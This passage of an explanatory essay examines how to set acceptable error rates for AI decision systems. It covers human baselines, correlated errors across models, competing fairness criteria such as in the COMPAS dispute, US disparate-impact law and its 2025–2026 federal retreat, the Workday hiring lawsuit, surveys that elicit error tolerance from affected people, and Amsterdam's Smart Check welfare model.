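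Critics also object that average human driving is a poor standard, and Streetsblog USA calls it "way too low". Surveys suggest that many people want machines to do better than people. The objection gets stronger as machines improve. A rival company could release a car with three times Waymo's rate of injury crashes and still comfortably beat average human drivers. If its passengers would otherwise have taken a Waymo, a regulator who kept to the human baseline would be accepting injuries that existing technology could prevent.

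For many jobs, nobody has measured the human error rate. Even on the roads, where police have kept records for decades, IIHS says about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate its competitors' crash rates. Caseworkers' mistakes in choosing claims are usually discovered only if a claimant complains. An agency that wants a human baseline should audit its staff's decisions before the system arrives, using the same random checks it plans for the system, because afterwards the staff will have seen the system's flags.

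Police facial recognition searches have no obvious human baseline, since no officer could look through 19 million custody photographs. The software allows searches that would otherwise never have happened, and those searches produce false leads. Police could compare investigations that use the software with similar ones that don't, counting both the crimes solved and the innocent people questioned. That would be a fair test, but it is much harder than comparing two readers of the same mammogram.

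### The same mistake everywhere

A human driver and a machine can have the same error rate but make quite different errors. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. This is probably because other people run into Waymo's cars, since Streetsblog USA reports that Waymo's cars rear-end other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers do.

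A more important difference is that every copy of a model makes the same mistakes. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. One update could correct the whole fleet, whereas human drivers have to be corrected individually. But until a company notices such a fault, it affects everyone in the same situation every time.

The same thing can happen to a person who applies to several organisations. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, all five will wrongly reject only one in 100,000 of the suitable people who apply to all of them. If they all use the same model, and it gives each applicant the same result every time, all five will wrongly reject one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so comparing the model with human recruiters one employer at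 a time would miss the difference.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured this in *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022). They divided the share of people every system fails by the share that independent errors would produce. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups, so an audit that compares groups could miss someone every system rejects. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared general-purpose model and depended on how developers had adapted it.

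Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues studied commercial services for text, images and speech in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). Across 11 datasets, they found that some people got a wrong result from every available service. When one service improved, most of the benefit went to people another service already handled correctly.

Human errors aren't independent either, because recruiters can share a prejudice as easily as companies can share a model. A fair comparison therefore sets how often models all fail the same person against how often people all do. Toups and colleagues made this comparison for skin disease. Both the AI models and the dermatologists were less accurate for some skin tones than for others, but only the models showed a racial disparity in how often they all failed on the same patient.

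Buying models from different companies may not do much to stop firms from rejecting the same people. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If that continues, competing firms could reject more of the same people even as each firm's own error rate falls.

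These studies mostly tested models on research data, so they show that repeated rejection can easily happen, but not how many job applicants it has affected. The consequences of a shared error also depend on the setting. When the number of jobs is fixed, someone else gets the job that a wrongly rejected applicant loses, but no other patient benefits when every hospital's software misses the same tumour. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), a theoretical paper by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, even found that a shared algorithm gives more applicants their first choice, although employers hire less suitable people and some applicants do worse.

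An operator can limit the repetition within its own system, for example by having someone who hasn't seen the model's score review any decision that is challenged, but it can't do so across a market, because an employer doesn't know who else has rejected an applicant. Only a regulator or researcher with access to several organisations' decisions about the same people could measure the rate of repetition across the market and check that it is no higher than the rate for human decisions.

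## The view that errors must not fall more heavily on some groups

An AI system can make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still concentrate those mistakes on one group. Egalitarians care about how a system distributes harm as well as how much harm it does. They hold that a low average error rate doesn't excuse such a concentration, especially when the group is already disadvantaged.

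Egalitarians argue partly that the same error often does more harm to disadvantaged people. Someone minimising total harm could accept this and give those errors more weight. But egalitarians also object to the unequal risk itself. The benefits agency can tell an honest claimant it wrongly flagged that every system makes mistakes and he was unlucky, but that doesn't answer an honest claimant who was six times as likely to be flagged because she filled in the form in her second language. Everyone gains from catching fraud, so she could reasonably ask why people like her should bear so much of the harm from its errors.

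### Four ways to compare groups

In the agency's example, 10,000 of the 99,000 honest claimants used a second language. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 frauds also came from people using a second language, and the system caught 90% of the frauds in each group.

| | Second language | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of fraud | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 3.3% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
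| Precision | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Selection rate (share of claims flagged) | 20.7% | 4.2% |

If false positive rates were equal, honest people in both groups would have the same chance of being flagged. Meeting this criterion would address the complaint of the honest claimant above, but the system clearly does not meet it.

The system does have equal false negative rates, since it misses the same share of frauds in each group. That criterion matters more when people who are flagged get help. If software misses more tumours in patients with darker skin, those patients can complain that an equally sick person with lighter skin would have had treatment.

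Equal precision means that a flag is right equally often in each group. Without it, people who treat all flags alike will misjudge members of some groups. A caseworker at the agency who does this will be far too suspicious of second-language claimants, because only about one in 23 flags on them is right, compared with more than one in five for everyone else.

Equal selection rates mean that the system picks the same share of each group, regardless of who deserves to be picked. This addresses the complaint that a group gets too few of the jobs or too many of the investigations. An auditor can check the rates without knowing which decisions were right, which is useful when the records are suspect, such as performance ratings from prejudiced managers. But an agency could achieve equal selection rates by flagging people who committed fraud in one group and honest people in the other.

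### The COMPAS dispute

A dispute over criminal justice software showed that these criteria can conflict. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of White defendants as lower risk.

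Northpointe replied that the tool was unbiased because it sorted Black and White defendants correctly at roughly the same rate, about 60%. ProPublica answered that things look very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp sided with the company, arguing that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both races.

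Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose a tool rates 60 of 100 Black defendants and 40 of 100 White defendants as high risk. In both groups, 60% of those rated high risk and 30% of those rated low risk reoffend, so a judge can read a rating the same way whatever the defendant's race. Yet the false positive rate is 46% for Black defendants and 28% for White defendants, close to what ProPublica found.

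Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general reason. The rates in any group obey the identity

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate and PPV is the precision. To see why, start with the share of the group that the tool rightly flags, which is p × (1 − FNR). Multiplying by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, the number of wrong flags for each right one, gives the share that it wrongly flags. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who will not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

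If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must therefore differ. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
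| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

Matching the false positive rates would require changing either precision or the share of reoffenders missed. Keeping precision at 70% while cutting the first group's false positive rate to 12.9% would mean missing 70% of its reoffenders instead of 30%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, a score can't meet three conditions at once: a given score means the same probability in both groups, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

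*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had mishandled dates in its data, which raised the apparent two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Precision figures calculated from those data are therefore too high, but the false positive and false negative rates hardly change, so the mistake does not refute the complaint against COMPAS.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

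The identity makes it necessary to choose between criteria, and the choice should depend on how a flag affects people. If a high score keeps a defendant in jail, there is a strong case for equal false positive rates, because people who would not have reoffended are losing their liberty. If the score decides who gets a place in a drug treatment programme, equal false negative rates seem more important.

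A serious objection to equalising false positive rates is that it usually requires a different threshold for each group, so a judge might release one defendant and detain another with the same estimated risk. Someone minimising total harm would call that arbitrary. An egalitarian can reply that the estimates are uncertain and that a single threshold exposes innocent people in different groups to unequal risks of detention, but either policy gives somebody a reasonable complaint.

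The identity also doesn't justify every large gap. In the benefits example, the two groups have the same base rate, so the identity doesn't require their false positive rates to differ. They differ because the system is worse at reading forms written in a second language. Differences in offending can't explain the gaps in the police face-search test either, because it counted false positives only in searches for people who weren't in the database.

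Better predictions shrink the gap in false positive rates even where base rates differ. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, raising precision to 95% and cutting the false negative rate to 5% would lower the false positive rates to 5% and about 2%. The ratio between them would stay the same, but the difference would fall from 17 percentage points to 3. An operator who attributes a large gap to differing base rates should therefore have to show that better data or a better model couldn't reduce it.

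The base rate may also be wrong. Studies of reoffending usually count new arrests or charges because nobody can observe every crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing. A tool could then have equal precision across groups in the recorded data while overstating the danger from that group.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

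American employment law has applied one version of the egalitarian view for more than 50 years. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Treating people differently because of one of these characteristics is called disparate treatment. Under disparate impact, an employer can also be liable for a neutral rule that disproportionately excludes one group, even if unintentionally. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of requiring staff to lift 100 pounds, which would exclude more women than men and is illegal without a business justification.

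The Supreme Court established the disparate-impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department memorandum *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) sets out how such a case proceeds. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

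The statute doesn't define how large an impact must be. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, supply a rule of thumb. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose software that screens job applications advances 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the four-fifths (80%) threshold. The software would have to advance at least 48 women to meet it.

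An employer who fails the rule faces closer examination but can still win. The Guidelines also let agencies disregard a large gap based on very few applicants, or act on a smaller one that is statistically significant and matters in practice.

As a limit on errors, the four-fifths rule has two weaknesses. First, the result depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. An employer who advances 99% of men and 90% of women passes with a ratio of 91%, but rejects women at ten times the rate of men. Second, the rule compares only selection rates, so it ignores whether the decisions were right. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are suitable for a job. The software advances 40 men, 36 of them suitable, and 36 women, 24 of them suitable. The ratio is 90%, but the software has rejected 28% of the suitable men and 52% of the suitable women. A buyer who wants to protect suitable applicants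 should also require a limit on the false negative rate in each group.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

The last step of a disparate-impact case matters especially for AI because developers can often build many models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of cases. Small choices, such as which inputs to include or which random numbers to start training with, can affect which people a model gets wrong.

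In the hiring example, the developer might retrain the software 50 times and find a version that is just as accurate but advances 50 women instead of 42. An employer who knowingly kept the old version would have trouble explaining why. Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have a duty to look for such models, since an applicant who sues can rarely retrain the company's software. The argument is persuasive where the search takes little work. But one of the 50 versions may look fairer on the test sample by luck, so the developer needs to check the chosen version on new data.

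The Office of Legal Counsel's reading of the law makes this search both more important and riskier for employers. The Office says an alternative must work just as well, including on cost, and that refusing one with no downside makes it more likely that the employer discriminated intentionally. An equally accurate model with a smaller gap could meet even that demanding test. But the Office also says that a neutral action taken to change the racial balance is itself intentional discrimination. An employer who chose between equally accurate models by comparing their results for each race could therefore face a claim from the group that did less well. The clearest way to reduce this risk is probably to look for the cause of the gap, such as an input unrelated to the job, and remove it on the ground that it makes predictions worse.

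### The federal retreat

The Office of Legal Counsel's memorandum is part of a broad withdrawal from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since stopped disparate-impact investigations. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, denounced its new enforcement plan, pointing to the growing use of AI hiring tools that can contain "inherent biases". In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

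The June 2026 memorandum argues that the doctrine as the EEOC had applied it is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after White firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled this unlawful in 2009. The Office concludes that disparate impact should be used only to uncover practices likely to involve intentional discrimination, and that employers need to show only a rational business reason for a practice.

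The worry about quotas is reasonable, and the Supreme Court shares it. But a test that looks for intent works poorly for AI systems, because a model can learn to use a postcode or a gap in employment as a stand-in for race or sex without anyone intending it. If the developer never compares groups, there will be no intent to find. In *Griggs*, the Court ruled against the employer even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

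The federal personnel office followed at the end of July by removing the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* explains. In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also gave up disparate-impact cases. It argued that they exceeded its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

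The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the Guidelines in November, effective January 2027. It had sent the proposal to the White House by October, but no final rule had been reported by early December. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending the reports in which larger employers state the race and sex of their workforce. The commissioners voted 2–1 to publish that proposal, according to the law firm Seyfarth, after Kotagal defended the data as necessary for disparate-impact claims. Without these reports, outsiders would find it harder to notice a gap.

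None of this repeals the statute. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) warns employers that without the Guidelines they would lose the accepted method of proving that a test is job-related. Courts may keep using the Guidelines' principles anyway.

Some states and cities are moving in the opposite direction. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The audits report the ratio of each group's selection rate to the highest group's rate, but the city sets no minimum ratio.

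The largest test of how the doctrine applies to AI is a private lawsuit that Derek Mobley filed in 2023 against Workday, which sells recruitment software. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Age discrimination falls under a separate statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel said it was not addressing.

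On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that collective and to reject group claims over race, sex, age and disability that could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that employers make the decisions and configure the features differently, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence its AI scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

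That last comparison is weak evidence. Most job applications fail at any employer, so similar stories from both sets of employers don't show that older applicants had the same chance of success at each. Testing that would require selection rates by age, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Whoever wins, a buyer should require group error rates from the start, because the case shows that they may be impossible to reconstruct after six years and thousands of vacancies.

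### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Employers and agencies often resist limits on group gaps because they expect to lose accuracy. Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani tested that expectation in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021). They studied real problems in which an organisation could help or inspect only a limited number of cases, including students at risk of dropping out and people who might return to jail without mental health care. They kept the total number of places fixed but chose a separate cut-off for each group so that recall was equal across groups. The gaps largely disappeared, and precision hardly fell.

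This can happen because people near the cut-off have similar scores. Suppose those just above it have a 41% chance of needing help and those just below it have a 39% chance. Replacing 50 of those above with 50 of those below would lose one correct selection on average. Closing a wide gap means selecting people further down the list, where each replacement loses more correct selections on average.

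The result therefore doesn't apply to every use. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward County data to estimate that if judges detained the same number of defendants but equalised false positive rates, the people released would commit about 7% more violent crime. Separate cut-offs may also be illegal. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, which rules out Rodolfa and colleagues' method for those tests.

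*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), by Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, found that developers could remove much of the gap between groups while keeping overall performance high on data from the original source. At new hospitals, however, the models that had been fairest often no longer were. A developer's proof of fairness may therefore not hold for an operator's patients, so the operator has to measure the gap again.

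These studies suggest that closing small gaps often reduces accuracy only slightly, but closing large ones may reduce it more. They measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, so if the record is biased, a model that departs from it may have lower measured accuracy while making better decisions.

### Equality by making people worse off

The benefits agency could give both groups a false positive rate of 20% by randomly flagging more honest people who filled in the form in their first language. This would wrongly flag 14,850 more people without reducing the risk for anyone in the second-language group. Philosophers call this levelling down. Derek Parfit used it in the 1990s to challenge the idea that equality is valuable in itself, because a change that harms some people and helps no one seems to have nothing in its favour.

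Software can do much the same thing without being asked to. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Haoran Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared nine ways of making these classifiers fairer, and found that the methods that achieved equality between groups did so by worsening performance for every group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, 2023) argues that this is a common result of defining fairness as equal rates, and that in medicine it means more missed illness.

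Many egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several, so they can call levelling down an improvement in one respect and still reject it overall. Some add that shared burdens have practical benefits, since the agency would probably repair the system sooner if it flagged officials' own families as often as it flags second-language claimants. Even if so, that is a poor reason to harm 14,850 people deliberately.

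A stronger reply is to aim for the lowest possible error rate in the group that fares worst, rather than for equal rates. Raising other groups' error rates then achieves nothing. A cap on each group's error rate, like the agency's 3% limit, has the same advantage and is easier to write into a contract.

A cap alone would still allow one group to face an error rate of 2.9% and another 0.1%. The agency could also set a maximum gap, say one percentage point. If the gap were larger, the agency would have to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, and narrowing the gap by raising another group's error rate would not count.

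## The view that those who bear the errors should set the limits

Somebody has to choose the figures in an error requirement, such as a 3% cap on wrong flags for every group of claimants, a cost ratio, a limit on failures per flight hour or a margin for being no worse than people. Supporters of the participatory view regard each figure as a judgement about what people should have to put up with, which no expert can work out from data. They think the people who will live with the errors, both users and affected persons, should make that judgement. They also think developers should find out what these people would tolerate before optimising a model, because optimising it builds in a preference for one kind of error over another.

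The argument is partly about knowledge, since a claimant knows better than an engineer what a month without benefits does to a household. It is also about authority, since supporters would consider a limit more legitimate if the people at risk had agreed to it, even if the benefits agency's officials would have chosen the same one. But few claimants could give a useful answer if simply asked what false positive rate they would accept.

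### Asking people how good is good enough

Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, designed a survey to learn whether users would accept a system's accuracy before anyone spends years improving it. People can answer the survey without knowing any statistics. One of the paper's examples is a home monitor that identifies which electrical appliances are running. Its developers reached 85 to 90% accuracy, and a later team spent several years raising that to 94%.

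The survey describes a product and gives its errors as counts, because research on reasoning suggests that people handle counts better than percentages. In one scenario, you use your clothes dryer ten times in three months. An appliance monitor reports eight of those uses correctly and mistakes the other two for a different appliance. It also reports the dryer twice when something else was running. Recall and precision are therefore both 80%. Each product has 16 scenarios, which combine four levels of recall (50%, 66%, 83% and 100%) with the same four levels of precision. For each scenario, people rate on a seven-point scale whether they would find the accuracy acceptable, whether the system would be useful and whether they would start using it.

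The researchers then look for the weight α that best predicts which scenarios people accept, using the score

score = precision^α × recall^(1 − α)

An α of 0 means people care only about recall, 1 means they care only about precision, and 0.5 means they care about both equally. A developer can tune the model to maximize this score instead of a standard measure that weights the two equally. In the first study, with each 0.01 increase in the score, the odds that someone would find the accuracy acceptable typically rose by about a fifth.

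Fifty people rated four imaginary products:

| Product | Fitted weight α |
|---|---|
| Home alarm that texts the owner about a stranger | 0.36 |
| Electricity monitor | 0.49 |
| App that locates colleagues in the office | 0.49 |
| Home alarm that calls the police about a stranger | 0.53 |

The two alarms recognise strangers in the same way, but one sends a text and the other calls the police. Suppose the developer can choose between a cautious setting, with 90% precision and 60% recall, and a sensitive one, with 60% precision and 90% recall. For the alarm that sends a text, the sensitive setting scores 0.78 and the cautious one 0.69. For the alarm that calls the police, the cautious setting scores slightly higher, at 0.74 to 0.73. People seem willing to put up with more false alarms when each one only makes them glance at their phone.

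The weights are imprecise, however. Two separate groups rated the text alarm, and their weights were 0.30 and 0.42. With about 25 people in each group, chance could explain that gap, which is about as wide as the gap between the text and police alarms in the group that rated both. The police alarm's true weight could plausibly be below 0.5, which would make the sensitive setting the better choice for both alarms. A developer should therefore check whether the preferred setting changes across the range of plausible weights.

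### Inferring the weights from choices

Another method, called metric elicitation, avoids ratings altogether. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, ask a person to choose between two classifiers, repeat this with other pairs, and work out the error weights that explain the choices. They give the example of a doctor who values a cancer test by

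value = a × true negatives + (1 − a) × true positives

where both are shares of all patients and a is a weight that the doctor could not easily state. By the same reasoning as in the cost formula, the best threshold for this doctor equals a. Finding the weight therefore means finding the threshold whose results the doctor likes best.

The search starts with five evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to 1, and the doctor makes four choices between neighbouring ones. It then keeps the half of the range around the doctor's favourite and repeats the process. After five rounds, or 20 choices, the range is about 0.03 wide. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that the method still works if some of the answers are wrong, but it assumes that the doctor's preferences fit the formula.

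Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, first tried this on people. Ten volunteers in their twenties compared pairs of cancer tests, presented as flow charts of what would happen to 100 patients. The weights inferred from these comparisons predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices in 15 further random pairs. The researchers did not compare this result with a simpler method. Assuming that everybody weighs the errors in the same way might have predicted many of the choices too.

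All ten volunteers said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. Their choices implied that a missed cancer was six or seven times as bad for six of them, about twice as bad for two, and about 31 times as bad for the other two. The search was coarse, so this last figure could be anywhere from 20 to 63. A test tuned to one volunteer would flag patients with a 3% chance of cancer, while a test tuned to another would flag them only above 36%, and the method can't settle which threshold to use.

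The volunteers also said that a description of each error's consequences, such as the financial and emotional effects, would have made it easier to choose. Anyone who uses the method to set a real limit should supply this information, because otherwise the weights will partly reflect people's guesses about what happens to a patient after a false alarm.

### Stated tolerance and experience

People's answers about an imaginary system may not match how they feel about a real one. Kay and colleagues tested this with 22 users of weather forecasts in Seattle. The participants rated the rain forecasts they already used, whose true accuracy was on record, and then rated imaginary versions with different errors. The researchers used the ratings of the imaginary versions to predict how acceptable each person would find the real forecast. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point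 scale.

An error of less than one point is less impressive than it sounds, because most people found their forecast acceptable, and guessing the middle rating every time would have been off by only 1.09 points. People also rated real forecasts higher than imaginary ones with the same accuracy, and differences in accuracy affected their ratings of real forecasts less. A developer who set a limit directly from the survey might therefore spend years meeting a stricter limit than users needed.

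Supporters can reply that the survey is still a good guide to which error people mind more. In the weather study, 88% said unexpected rain was worse than a dry day when rain was forecast, and the fitted weight also leaned slightly towards recall. A developer could use the survey to set a provisional limit and revise it after a trial. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) suggests taking the comparisons from A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and sees which does better.

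People who bear the errors can set the limits only if they notice the errors. Someone caught in the rain knows the forecast was wrong, but someone under investigation for fraud may never learn that software flagged her claim. People may also put up with errors they haven't agreed to. A person who depends on benefits can't switch to another agency, so a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that the error rate is acceptable.

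### Whose tolerance counts?

Kay and colleagues asked people to imagine owning the alarm. If it calls the police about a visiting cousin, the mistake is awkward for the owner, but the cousin has to explain himself to an officer, so he would probably put much more weight on precision than the owner would. Averaging their weights would be a poor compromise because the result would depend on how many owners and cousins happened to answer the survey.

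Letting each party set a limit on the error it bears seems fairer. Claimants could set the benefits agency's maximum acceptable false positive rate, and taxpayers' representatives could set its minimum acceptable recall. If they chose 2% and 60%, the agency's high threshold would meet both limits, since it wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants and finds 70% of the frauds. If claimants insisted on 0.5%, there might be no threshold that met both limits. The parties would then have to look for a better model or make being flagged less harmful.

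Asking the general public instead can leave the people at risk of errors with little protection. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, studied the EU's screening of airline passengers for terrorists and other serious criminals. The system's real accuracy is secret, but they write that even at 99.9% it would wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year. From a representative survey of 1,550 adults in Finland, they estimated that the public would accept a false positive rate of 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel, though a false positive had the same consequences in both.

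With the same number of passengers, a rate of 14.7% would mean more than 70 million wrong flags a year, and staff would have to review each one. Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns' strong trust in the authorities may explain the result. They also question whether people can take account of harms to other people's privacy. If they can't, a majority could easily approve errors that it expects a minority to suffer. For example, a vote among all the benefits agency's claimants could leave the second-language minority with its 20% false positive rate.

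To prevent this, the agency could ask each group about its own risk and not let other groups outvote it. But it couldn't simply reuse answers from another agency or another kind of decision. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) presented 777 people in the United States with imaginary systems for insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants had to choose between flawed systems, such as a hiring system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct and one that favoured nobody but was highly inaccurate.

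Their choices depended heavily on the setting. Many also regarded unfair results as inaccurate, which makes their answers harder to interpret when a question asks them to trade fairness against accuracy. Using hair colour makes respondents less likely to side with their own race. But it also removes the history that makes racial discrimination so serious, and people might accept a bias towards brunettes that they would reject if it favoured White applicants.

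### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam did far more than most operators to consult the people its system would affect. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud after using an algorithm to profile them. It resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents an investigation of the project by three newsrooms, including MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The methods and detailed figures are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

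Until then, a caseworker had read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, be right more often and show less bias than its caseworkers. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

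The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The final version did not use age, gender or nationality. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, describes how one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated and a third made the decision.

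To measure bias, the city chose what it called the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in their group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports compared this with other measures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
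| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but their false positive rate was 70% higher. The city's measure understates the gap because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in the data had applications that needed no investigation. By the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants even look worse off. Applicants whose applications needed no investigation would probably care most about the false positive rate, so which measure to use was a good question to put to the people affected.

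In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project, but in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site with the city's own account, members considered variables such as year of birth discriminatory and objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. About 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables, then continued the project.

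In May 2022 the team tested the model on 11 months of recent applications. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team also measured its caseworkers' bias, which operators rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

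The team then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases that hadn't. The reweighting almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as migrant women, even if it treated migrants fairly as a whole.

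The city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications between April and August 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Investigations increased, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. One likely cause is that the threshold for flagging was set too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the bias.

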